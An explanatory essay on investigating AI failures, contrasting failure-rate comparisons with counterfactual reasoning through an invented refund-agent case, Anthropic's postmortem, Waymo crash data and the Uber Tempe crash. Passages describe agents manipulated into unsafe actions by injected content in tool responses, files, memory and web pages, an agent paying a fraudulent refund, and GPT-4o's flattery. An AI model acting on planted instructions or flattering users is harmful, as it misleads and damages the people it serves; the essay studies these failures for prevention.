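# Finding the cause of an AI system failure: rates across many cases and counterfactuals about one incident

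## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Investigators of AI failures try to find out why an AI system already in use did harm, or did something it should have refused to do. They have two kinds of evidence. They can compare how often such failures occur with and without a suspected cause, or they can ask whether a particular failure would have happened if something had been different. The two kinds of evidence do not always lead to the same answer, and some people who study accidents doubt that there is a single cause.

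An invented case shows where the two kinds of evidence differ. A shop operates a support agent, a language model that answers customers and can call a software tool to refund them. The agent looks up the shop's rules by searching an index of policy documents. The shop began giving a random half of conversations a new index and left the other half on the old one. A week later, a customer asked for a large refund and falsely claimed that a manager had approved it. The agent should have refused, but it issued the refund. The conversation was in the half with the new index.

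Did the new index cause the refund? Nothing told so far settles it.

### General and singular claims

It is easy to answer the wrong question. "The new index causes wrong refunds" is a general causal claim, which says that one kind of thing raises the rate of another. "The new index caused this refund" is a singular causal claim, which says that one event caused another. *Singular and General Causal Relations* (Glennan, 2009) illustrates the distinction with butter. The general claim is that heating butter causes it to melt, and the singular claim is that the heat Glennan applied to his butter one evening caused that butter to melt. Philosophers also call these type and token causation, and American courts call them general and specific causation.

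Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose the new index raises the rate of wrong refunds, but for this customer's request it gave the agent exactly the passages that the old index would have returned. Then the new index had no effect on this refund. Elliott Sober makes the same point about a smoker called Harry in his half of Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*. Even if smoking raises the risk of a heart attack, and Harry smokes and then has one, something else may have caused it.

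Now suppose instead that the new index lowers the overall rate of wrong refunds, but in this conversation it turned up a stray memo about managers' discretion, which led the agent to pay a refund it would otherwise have refused. The index caused this refund, although it generally prevents such refunds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) collects similar, older examples. Someone reaches for his cigarettes, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet, although reaching for cigarettes does not generally stain carpets. A general causal claim can also be true without any instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, although nobody has ever drunk one.

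Sober compares two harder cases. In one, a squirrel kicks a golf ball that is rolling towards the cup, which lowers its chance of going in, but the ball ricochets and drops in anyway. In the other, someone sprays a healthy plant with defoliant, which lowers its chance of survival, but the plant survives. The probabilities have the same structure in both cases, yet people say that the kick caused the ball to drop in, but not that the spray caused the plant to live. Sober takes this to suggest that probabilities alone cannot define singular causation. If he is right, the shop could know the exact failure rate under each index and still not know what happened in this conversation.

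Philosophers disagree about how closely the two kinds of claim are related. Some treat general claims as summaries of singular ones. Others, including Hume and Mill, hold that a singular claim is true partly because some wider regularity covers the case. Ellery Eells thought that neither kind is more basic and called claims on the two levels "quite independent" of each other, a conclusion that Christopher Hitchcock disputes in *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall*. An investigator can leave most of this open. The examples require only that a singular claim does not follow directly from a general one, which is compatible with using general claims as evidence.

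According to *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019), the usual distinction mixes two contrasts, one between single cases and populations and one between looking forward and looking back. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) separates them with the example of Ann, who has a headache. Before taking an aspirin, she can ask whether it will help. After the headache goes, she can ask whether the aspirin cured it. Both questions are about Ann alone. A good trial on people like her is good evidence for the first question, because the unknown is a future event. But when she asks the second, she already knows that she took the aspirin and recovered, and the only unknown is whether the aspirin caused the recovery. The shop is looking forward when it decides which index to use next week, and looking back when it asks about this refund.

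### Terms for the rest of the inquiry

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if this conversation had used the old index, the agent would have refused". It is only as precise as the alternative it specifies, which Dawid and colleagues call the foil. "Without the new index" could mean that the agent searched the old one or that it had no policy documents to search, and the conversation might end differently in each case. In the shop's experiment, the old index is a natural foil. Everything else, including the customer's lie, has to stay the same.

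The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, so one outcome can have several causes. If the agent would have refused the refund under the old index, and would also have refused it had the customer told the truth, then the new index and the lie are both causes of the refund by this test. Dawid and colleagues therefore advise saying "a cause" instead of "the cause".

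A contributing condition is anything that helped bring the failure about. In the refund case, the candidates include the index, the lie, and the agent's access to a tool that could pay out large sums. The root cause is the contributing condition that an investigation singles out, usually because changing it would prevent a recurrence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a similar rule for choosing the primary failure mode in a session: the one whose prevention would most have reduced the bad outcome. Under such a rule, the shop is more likely to name the index than the lie, because it can withdraw the index but not the lie.

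Investigators reason from general laws and the record of the case. A general law is a regularity, exact or statistical, that supports a claim about cases nobody has observed. If the refund tool pays whenever the agent sends it a valid request, that is an exact law. If agents pay more often when a customer claims a manager's approval, that is a statistical law. The record of the case is the particular facts known about the incident. Here, those are the customer's message, the versions of the index and the model, the settings, the passages the search returned, and the order of events.

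Records are often incomplete. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that some of the evidence closest to the decision, including the full text given to the model, exists only briefly and is rarely preserved. Their hypothetical example is a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. Plausible causes include its fine-tuning data, a corrupted document, planted instructions, a model update and weak payment controls. The firm using the assistant can replay the parts it controls but cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can examine the training data. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can reach only a much less certain conclusion.

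### The same division in work on AI incidents

Research on AI incidents makes a similar distinction. In their July review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) separate single-incident causal analysis, which reconstructs what happened in one event and why, from aggregate analysis, which looks across incidents for patterns, recurring contributors and emerging risks. They call incident analysis "nascent in AI safety". Safety-critical industries such as aviation have long done both kinds of analysis, drawing on formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses.

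*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a method for investigating a single incident. The method traces the incident through system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as malicious text on a web page, and cognitive errors such as misreading a request. Each factor is a hypothesis, and the paper lists the logs and documents an investigator would need to test it.

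*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) provides aggregate evidence, sorting 150 incidents from production systems by the part that failed. The largest group, with 38 incidents, is retrieval, the step at which a system looks up documents. That count is weak evidence against the shop's new index because the collection holds only failures. Without the number of successful look-ups, nobody can tell whether a given kind of retrieval raises the failure rate. The collection also admitted only incidents that already had a documented root cause analysis, so its totals rest on 150 judgements about single cases. These totals are not a comparison of failure rates, which the shop can make because its random split also covers the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

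Reviewing incidents one at a time can miss harm that is clear only when they are considered together. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which at its peak generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image alone might score 2 or 3 for severity on that paper's scale, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5.

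More recent work has begun to combine the two approaches. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) treat the report of one incident as a causal claim. They rebuild the incident offline, along with a matched control that lacks only the blamed cause, and run agents repeatedly on both. This produces a comparison of rates from a single incident. They distinguish the size of the effect in the rebuilt setting from how far it applies to the original incident.

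### Three views, and what hangs on them

*From Type to Token* (2026) describes how claims about kinds of event are usually paired with regularities across populations, and claims about one event with counterfactuals. People disagree about how to explain a particular failure. One view is that the most trustworthy evidence about causes comes from comparing failure rates with and without the suspected cause. The main rival view is that the cause of a failure is whatever it would not have happened without, so investigators have to work out what would have happened in that case without the suspected cause. A third view is that failures come from many conditions acting together, and that investigators who name one root cause have chosen it rather than discovered it.

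Official reporting forms already differ in how they describe causes. Sidhu and colleagues report that under the European Commission's template for serious incidents, a company first states the likely cause, then gives definitive root causes in a final report. Under the OECD's framework, an AI system can be marked as either a direct cause or a contributing factor. Neither wording explains how to find the cause. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI required root cause analysis, but that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

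Which view is more useful depends partly on what the answer is for. Sidhu and colleagues name prevention as the main goal of incident analysis. To prevent more failures, the shop most needs to know how the new index will affect future conversations. Whether this customer's lie would have worked anyway matters much less. A single case is still useful for finding things to fix. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that leaks a user's data after reading planted instructions on a web page. Better input filtering and blocking the page would both help, and nobody has to decide which gap was the real cause before fixing both.

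A liability claim concerns a single case. Suppose another company had supplied the index and the shop wanted its money back. The supplier could reply that this refund would have gone out under the old index too, and the shop could not refute that with a higher average rate alone. Dawid and colleagues describe the same difficulty for a patient who sues over a drug's side effect. Even if everyone agrees that she took the drug and fell ill, she has to show that she would not have fallen ill without it. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) write in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a since-updated manual for American judges, that a causal finding about one plaintiff is "beyond the limits of epidemiology". They add that courts have nonetheless built up a substantial body of precedent on using group studies for that purpose.

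Legislators can also decide that a general claim is enough. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, a court presumes the causal link once the claimant has shown that the product was defective and that the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes the presumption as rebuttable. Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that claimants need not prove the link again where similar cases have shown that such a defect typically causes such a harm. The rule covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. It changes who has to prove what, but does not strengthen the evidence about the single case.

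Someone who wants to understand the refund also needs a singular claim. Sober argues that Harry's smoking explains his heart attack only if it caused that heart attack, and that the general fact that smoking causes heart attacks is not enough. Sometimes no single condition explains a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made the model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, although each had looked beneficial alone. If that guess is right, an investigator who tested the changes one by one could have ruled them all out.

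## The case for comparing rates across many deployments

Anyone at the shop who reads the log of the wrong refund will probably find something to blame, perhaps a passage the search returned about managers' discretion or a check the agent skipped. Either seems a plausible cause once the reader knows how the conversation ended. But the same passage and skipped check may also appear in the logs of conversations that ended correctly, which nobody reads because nobody complained. The log of one failure cannot show whether failures are more common when those things are present. People who trust rates think an investigator has to find that out first.

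Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, criticise the common practice of asking a person or a language model to read a finished run and name what went wrong. They argue that the resulting label cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it, even if the reader is blinded.

Small effects are also invisible in single cases. In the invented refund case, the agent pays 30 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations under the new index and 10 per 10,000 under the old one. Under the new index, 9,970 of every 10,000 conversations still end without a wrong refund, and the other 30 may look much like the failures under the old index, so a reviewer could read any of them closely without suspecting that the rate had tripled.

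### From regularities to rates

The idea that we learn about causes from repetition goes back at least to David Hume. In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that when one event causes another, we see the second follow the first but never observe a power that connects them. We can observe that events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first, but only after seeing the sequence more than once.

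John Stuart Mill turned this into methods of investigation in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement collects cases in which the effect occurred and looks for the one circumstance they share. The shop would apply it by gathering its wrong refunds and looking for what they have in common. They have many things in common, including the model, the refund tool and the shop's opening message, but the conversations that went well share these too, so these features alone can't explain the errors.

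Mill's method of difference compares a case in which the effect occurred with one in which it did not, where the two differ in only one circumstance. That circumstance is the cause, or an indispensable part of it. In his example, a man in full health is shot through the heart and dies, and the wound is the only circumstance that changed. The shop cannot find two conversations that match so closely. An exact regularity would also require the new index to produce a wrong refund every time, and it does not. Modern designs therefore compare how often the effect occurs in groups that are alike on average.

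### Three designs

The shop's random split is the design closest to Mill's method of difference. Because chance decides which index each conversation gets, dishonest customers, large orders and busy evenings fall about equally into both halves. The shop defines a wrong refund in advance, and the reviewers do not know which index the agent used. The experiment could still go wrong, for example if a customer who is refused starts a second conversation and lands in the other half, so it would be safer to assign customers than conversations.

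At the end, the shop compares the two rates. The risk ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3. The risk difference is 30 minus 10, or 20 extra wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations. The ratio measures how strongly the index affects the failure rate, and the difference measures how much harm it does. If wrong refunds rose from one to three per million conversations, the ratio would still be 3, but few shops would give up a better index to prevent two extra wrong refunds per million.

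The shop can trust these numbers more if it has counted more conversations. Suppose each half contains 10,000. If the index made no difference, each of the 40 wrong refunds would be equally likely to fall in either half, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about twice in 1,000 experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is about 1.5 to 6.1, so the shop can be fairly sure that the new index is worse, but not that it is exactly three times worse. With only 1,000 conversations in each half, the same rates would give about three wrong refunds in one half and one in the other, and chance alone would split four refunds at least that unevenly more often than not.

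Many companies change a system for everyone at once, so they can only compare failure rates before and after the change. Suppose the shop had moved every conversation to the new index on a Monday, and wrong refunds had risen from 10 to 30 per 10,000. If a video teaching people to claim a manager's approval had spread that weekend, the index might have had nothing to do with the rise. This is an example of confounding, in which the groups being compared also differ in something else that affects the failure rate. The shop could check whether another shop that kept its old index saw a similar rise, or switch back and see whether the rate falls. With the random split, the shop would not need to know about the video, because people who had watched it would be in both halves.

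The third design starts from the outcomes. The shop takes its 40 wrong refunds and draws 400 conversations at random from those that went well. Of the wrong refunds, 30 involved the new index and 10 the old, so the odds are 3 to 1. Of the 400 others, about half involved each index, so the odds are about even. The ratio of these odds, called the odds ratio, is about 3, which is close to the risk ratio because wrong refunds are rare. The shop needs only 440 logs for this instead of 20,000, but it can't tell from them how often the agent fails. The sample of successes must also be representative. If the shop had mostly kept successful logs from the old index, the new one would look worse than it is.

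Without data on successful conversations, the shop would know only that three quarters of its wrong refunds involved the new index. It should expect the same share from a harmless index that handled three quarters of the conversations.

### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

Rates can also mislead when investigators combine too much in one figure. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs the company's Claude models, all active at some point between early August and mid-September that year.

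The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes made the system drop the most probable next word. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected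 by the second or third fault.

At first, Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so some users saw bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and the reports did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

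If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and ruins every one of them, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points, which a noisy evaluation can easily miss. The rate also depends on whether it counts requests or users. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server.

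The overall rates concealed the faults, but single failures were no easier to interpret. With the compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. A finer comparison, between requests that reached the right servers and requests that did not, would have helped most with the first fault. Anthropic took a similar approach in its remedies. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of the system, and said it would run quality checks continuously in production. Engineers did not rely on rates alone, though, and also traced the compiler bug with a short program that reproduced it.

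### Failures without a denominator

Anthropic could in principle count all its requests, the total needed to calculate a failure rate. Most people who study AI failures don't have that total because their collections, like the 150 production incidents discussed earlier, contain only failures.

Even the number of failures, the numerator of the rate, is uncertain. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's monitor draws its cases from reports of harm in reputable media, while two other major public databases also accept submissions from the public. One of these, the AI Incident Database, ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions, so a rise in its total could mean more failures, more use of AI or more active contributors. The definitions differ as well. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, whereas the OECD counts only harm that has occurred. There is also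 no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

Self-driving cars show why crash counts need to be compared with distance driven. American operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, but not how far their cars have driven. NHTSA warns that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", partly because several companies may report the same crash. The counts can still sound alarming. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records of 797 crashes in six months involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

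In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to discard most of these reports to calculate a rate. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate hitting a car. Of the remaining 736, they judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 to the police. They needed this last step because companies had to report even trivial contact at the time, while about half of all crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police.

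Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo publishes its mileage, so the researchers could divide the 64 crashes by about 50 million miles to get 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. The rate ratio is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40), so Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile.

The count and the rate can move in opposite directions. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 such crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because the cars drove so much further. Comparing companies is harder. Waymo accounts for 488 of the 736 incidents and its former rival Cruise for 141, but other companies do not publish comparable mileage. Without it, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, nobody can know their crash rates.

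Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it uses public crash reports so that others can check them.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive in a statement that people should judge self-driving cars by consistent data over millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. The public has not always judged them this way. Teoh and colleagues recall that a single crash was enough to shut down Uber's programme, and another to shut down Cruise's. Both crashes needed investigation, but neither could show whether the cars crashed more often than human drivers do.

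### Confounding after the denominator

Comparing crash rates can be misleading when the cars are driven in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of crashes involving human drivers. The study could exclude motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human driver, but it lacked the mileage data by speed limit needed to adjust for differences on other roads. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed were also empty, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but that figure is based on two crashes.

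Waymo makes some of these corrections itself. Its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the comparison depends heavily on where the miles were driven. The company adjusts the benchmark to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Another problem is that the comparison may not show why the crash rates differ. According to Infobae, some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, including old ones, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. If they are right, the lower crash rate is real, but the self-driving software does not account for all of the difference. A general causal claim has to specify what differs between the groups, and these groups differ in almost every way.

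Researchers who study AI agents face the same problem when they read failed runs and count what went wrong. For example, MAST, a taxonomy that Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025, sorts failures in systems of cooperating agents into 14 kinds, derived from 150 recorded runs. One kind is verification failure, in which the agents do not properly check their work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote MAST's observation that such failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Poor checking may still cause failures, but finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused that failure. Researchers need to know how much more common it is in failed runs, which requires labeling the successful ones too.

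Pakhomov and Nijkamp reanalysed ActBench, a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, and showed how misleading a share of failures can be. ActBench pairs harmless tasks with versions that contain an attack, and comes with 24,000 recorded runs. The attacker hides malicious content in something the agent will read, which may be a response from an online service or something local, such as a file, the agent's stored memory or the description of a tool. The researchers asked which route leads to more unsafe actions.

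| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Runs with an attack | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Attack runs with an unsafe action | 7,810 | 1,389 |
| Share of all unsafe runs | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Unsafe runs as a share of attack runs | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Service responses carried the attack in 84.9% of the unsafe runs, but also in 84.6% of the labelled task pairs, so the first figure alone is not a reason to guard that route first. The share of attack runs that were unsafe is almost the same for service responses as for other routes. After adjusting for the kind of harmful behaviour and the method of attack, the researchers found an odds ratio of 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Service responses could therefore be somewhat safer than other routes, or they could double the odds of an unsafe action.

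Even that estimate is weakly supported, because only one method of attack occurs with both routes. The groups also differ in ways unrelated to the attacks. Agents failed 13.5% of the harmless tasks paired with service attacks, against 8.8% of those paired with local ones. When the researchers kept only the runs in which they could find the point where the agent first met the malicious content, the local route appeared more dangerous, at 65.8% against 58.5%. But they could find that point in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the local ones, just short of the 70% they had required. They concluded that they could not identify an effect in either direction from the data.

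### Better samples

Defenders of rates can accept all of this. ActBench lacks a balanced set of tasks for this purpose, but its makers could create one by planting each attack in both places within the same task and logging when the agent reads it. To improve crash data, Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, place and whether a human was supervising, and they want the crash database to mark one main record per crash. Since June 2025, the federal rules have also excluded much of the trivial damage that made earlier reports hard to compare with police records. Researchers who collect reports of AI incidents could ask for samples of uneventful use alongside the failures.

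Pakhomov and Nijkamp want more than this. They propose standards for restarting an agent from a saved point and changing only what it sees of its history. But they mainly criticize studies that only observe finished runs. The shop intervened by assigning the new index at random, so its evidence is much stronger than a tally of labels, even though both consist of rates.

Better sampling requires a lot of data. By a standard calculation, the shop needs about 7,800 conversations in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 30 wrong refunds per 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 10 to 12, it needs about 430,000 in each half. A large company may handle that many quickly, but a small shop may never do so. When a serious failure has happened only once, investigators do not yet have a useful rate to compare.

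## The case for asking what would have happened in this incident

By March 2018, Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one route through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. That month, one of them struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had been in while driving themselves over the previous eighteen months. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, and none involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. Ranking the dangers by how often they had occurred would have put rear-end collisions first.

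People who prefer counterfactuals say that the NTSB had to explain this death, and that its cause may have been too rare to appear in any count. For example, Uber's software could not predict that a pedestrian might intend to cross the road away from a crosswalk, and nobody could have found that gap by counting rear-end collisions. A common cause of failures may also have played no part in this one. Tiredness, drugs and mechanical faults cause many crashes, but the NTSB found no evidence that the operator in the driver's seat was tired or impaired, or that the car had a mechanical fault. Similarly, the new index may not have contributed to the invented refund, even though it raises the rate of wrong refunds.

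### Dependence

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) describes the but-for test as how courts usually frame a question about one person's injury. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter on investigating failures in high-technology systems, describes how accident investigators similarly use counterfactuals to separate the causes of an incident from its surroundings.

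The philosopher David Lewis's 1973 paper *Causation* built a theory on this idea. It began with Hume, who had defined a cause by regularity and then added, as if it were the same thing, that without the cause the effect would never have existed. The two definitions are not equivalent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* says it is difficult to understand how Hume could have confused them. Most later philosophers developed the regularity definition. Lewis thought they had repeatedly failed to deal with its counterexamples, so he developed the counterfactual one.

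According to Lewis, an event E depends causally on a separate event C when two counterfactuals are true: if C had occurred, E would have occurred, and if C had not occurred, E would not have occurred. When both events did occur, the first is automatically true, so only the second, the but-for test, needs checking. To decide whether a counterfactual is true, we consider the possible worlds that fit its "if" clause and otherwise differ least from what actually happened. For the refund, that means a world in which the random draw gave this conversation the old index and everything before the draw was the same. We don't consider a world in which the shop never opened, which would also lack the new index, because it is much less like ours.

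Lewis then defined causation as a chain of these dependences. If the payment depended on the agent's decision, and the decision depended on a memo the search returned, then the memo caused the payment. His theory has many critics, but one of them, Tim Maudlin, writes that no one would now deny some deep connection between causation and counterfactuals.

### Pearl's three steps

It is often hard to judge which possible situation differs least from the actual one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced that judgement with a calculation in his book *Causality* (2000). The investigator first writes a structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each variable depends on others. Some variables represent facts that nobody recorded. The investigator then computes the counterfactual in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

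A simple model of the refund needs three equations. The index and the search terms determine which passages the agent reads. The passages, the customer's message and the agent's disposition determine whether it decides to pay. The decision determines whether the money goes out. "Disposition" here means everything unrecorded that affects how the agent responds to a claim of approval, including the randomness in a language model's choice of words. Suppose the agent had one of three dispositions. It would have refused whatever it read, paid only if a passage seemed to support the claim, or paid on the customer's word alone.

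In the first step, the investigator uses the record to infer the unrecorded facts. The log shows that the search returned a memo about managers' discretion and that the agent paid, which rules out a disposition to refuse no matter what it read. Suppose the log also shows that the customer claimed a manager's approval before the search, and that the agent replied that it could not pay without checking the policy. Then it probably would not have paid on the customer's word alone. Most likely, it would pay only if it found a passage that supported payment.

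In the second step, the investigator replaces the new index, the suspected cause, with the old one. The customer still lies, the model version stays the same, and the agent keeps the disposition inferred in the first step.

In the third step, the investigator works out what would have happened with the old index. The same search terms return only a rule that staff must record approvals in the order system. An agent that needs a supporting passage would have refused the refund after reading that rule, so the new index was probably a cause.

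The first step separates this calculation from a forecast because it uses everything in the log, including the fact that the agent paid, to work out what kind of case this was. If the agent's earlier reply were missing from the log, two dispositions would remain possible, and the investigator could give only a probability. The result also depends on the equations, and nobody can write down an exact equation for how a language model reaches a decision.

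### Backup causes

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. In July 1999 a fire broke out in the engine room of the *Nanticoke*, a cargo ship. According to *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, fuel sprayed from a filter on a generator and probably ignited on one of two hot parts, an uncovered exhaust manifold or a small tap on the cylinder head. Suppose the manifold ignited the fuel, but the fuel would otherwise have reached the tap a moment later and ignited there. Then the ship would have caught fire even with the manifold covered, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the manifold did not cause the fire.

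Now suppose the shop also has a batch agent that goes through refund requests every night and pays any that the chat agent has not paid. The customer's lie would have fooled it too. Let A be 1 if the chat agent pays and 0 if it does not, let B be the same for the batch agent, and let R be 1 if the customer gets the refund. The equations are:

B = not A

R = A or B

| | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
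| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| But-for test: change A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change A to 0 and hold B at its actual value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chat agent issued the refund, so the batch agent didn't. If the chat agent had refused, the batch agent would have issued the refund that night, and the customer would still have got the money. Under the but-for test, the chat agent therefore did not cause the customer to get the money, although it issued the refund.

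Lewis's chains solve some versions of this problem. Suppose the chat agent marks the request as settled before calling the refund tool, and the batch agent skips settled requests. Once the request is marked, the refund depends on the tool call, and the call depends on the chat agent's decision, so the chain is complete. But if the batch agent instead checks at midnight whether the money has gone out, it remains ready as a backup until the refund is paid. The refund then depends on no earlier step, and the chain breaks. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, called it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis breaks down.

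Joseph Halpern and Pearl changed the but-for test. In the simplest version of their definition, which Halpern published in 2015, an event is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold. First, both occurred. Second, there is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that changing the event removes the outcome when those variables are held at their actual values. Third, the proposed cause contains no unnecessary parts. If the set is empty, the second condition is the but-for test. In the refund case, the investigator puts B in the set. The batch agent paid nothing, so B stays at 0. Changing A to 0 then leaves the customer without a refund, so the chat agent's payment is a cause.

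However, the definition can also count something as a cause when most people would not. Suppose the shop's software sends each chat to one of two identical copies of the agent, and either copy would have paid this refund. If the software sends the chat to copy 1, most people would say that this routing did not cause the refund. But if the model has a separate variable for whether each copy pays, the investigator can hold copy 2 at "did not pay" and change the routing. Copy 1 no longer receives the chat, copy 2 still does not pay, and no refund is paid, so the definition counts the routing as a cause. The equations have the same structure as in the backup case, much as Sober's golf ball and plant had the same probabilities. The philosopher Ned Hall raised this problem using the example of a train that could reach its station by either of two tracks.

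Halpern and Pearl reply that a causal claim always depends on the model used. If a single variable records which copy handled the chat, the refund is issued whichever copy that is, so the routing is not a cause. A separate variable for each copy makes sense if one could fail while the other kept working. An investigator therefore has to defend the choice of variables as well as the conclusion, but engineers can at least check whether the two copies can fail independently.

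### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Tempe investigation examined several ways events could have gone differently. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* shows that the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "unknown object" and "vehicle", and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at full force if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

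The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated what would have happened with it on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle based on video from the car. Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing, the sensors worked perfectly, and the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In 17 variations, the car missed her because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

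The NTSB calculated how much time an attentive operator would have had to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian would have been within a driver's normal field of view. Braking tests at the site suggested that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop. An attentive operator would therefore have had almost two seconds to notice her and start braking, or 3.5 seconds if the operator had seen her as soon as the sensors detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

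In a third test, Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, began braking with more than 4 seconds left, and avoided her. By then Uber had changed how the software predicted people's paths, how it used their earlier positions and when it braked, so the simulation cannot show which change mattered.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Its counterfactuals alone do not support that ranking, because either an attentive operator or working emergency brakes would probably have prevented the death. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green calls the choice inexplicable, given that the NTSB's report explains how people lose vigilance after many uneventful trips.

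The alternatives were still useful for deciding what to change. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 at no more than 25 mph, with Volvo's emergency braking left on, the one-second delay removed, and a second person in each car.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

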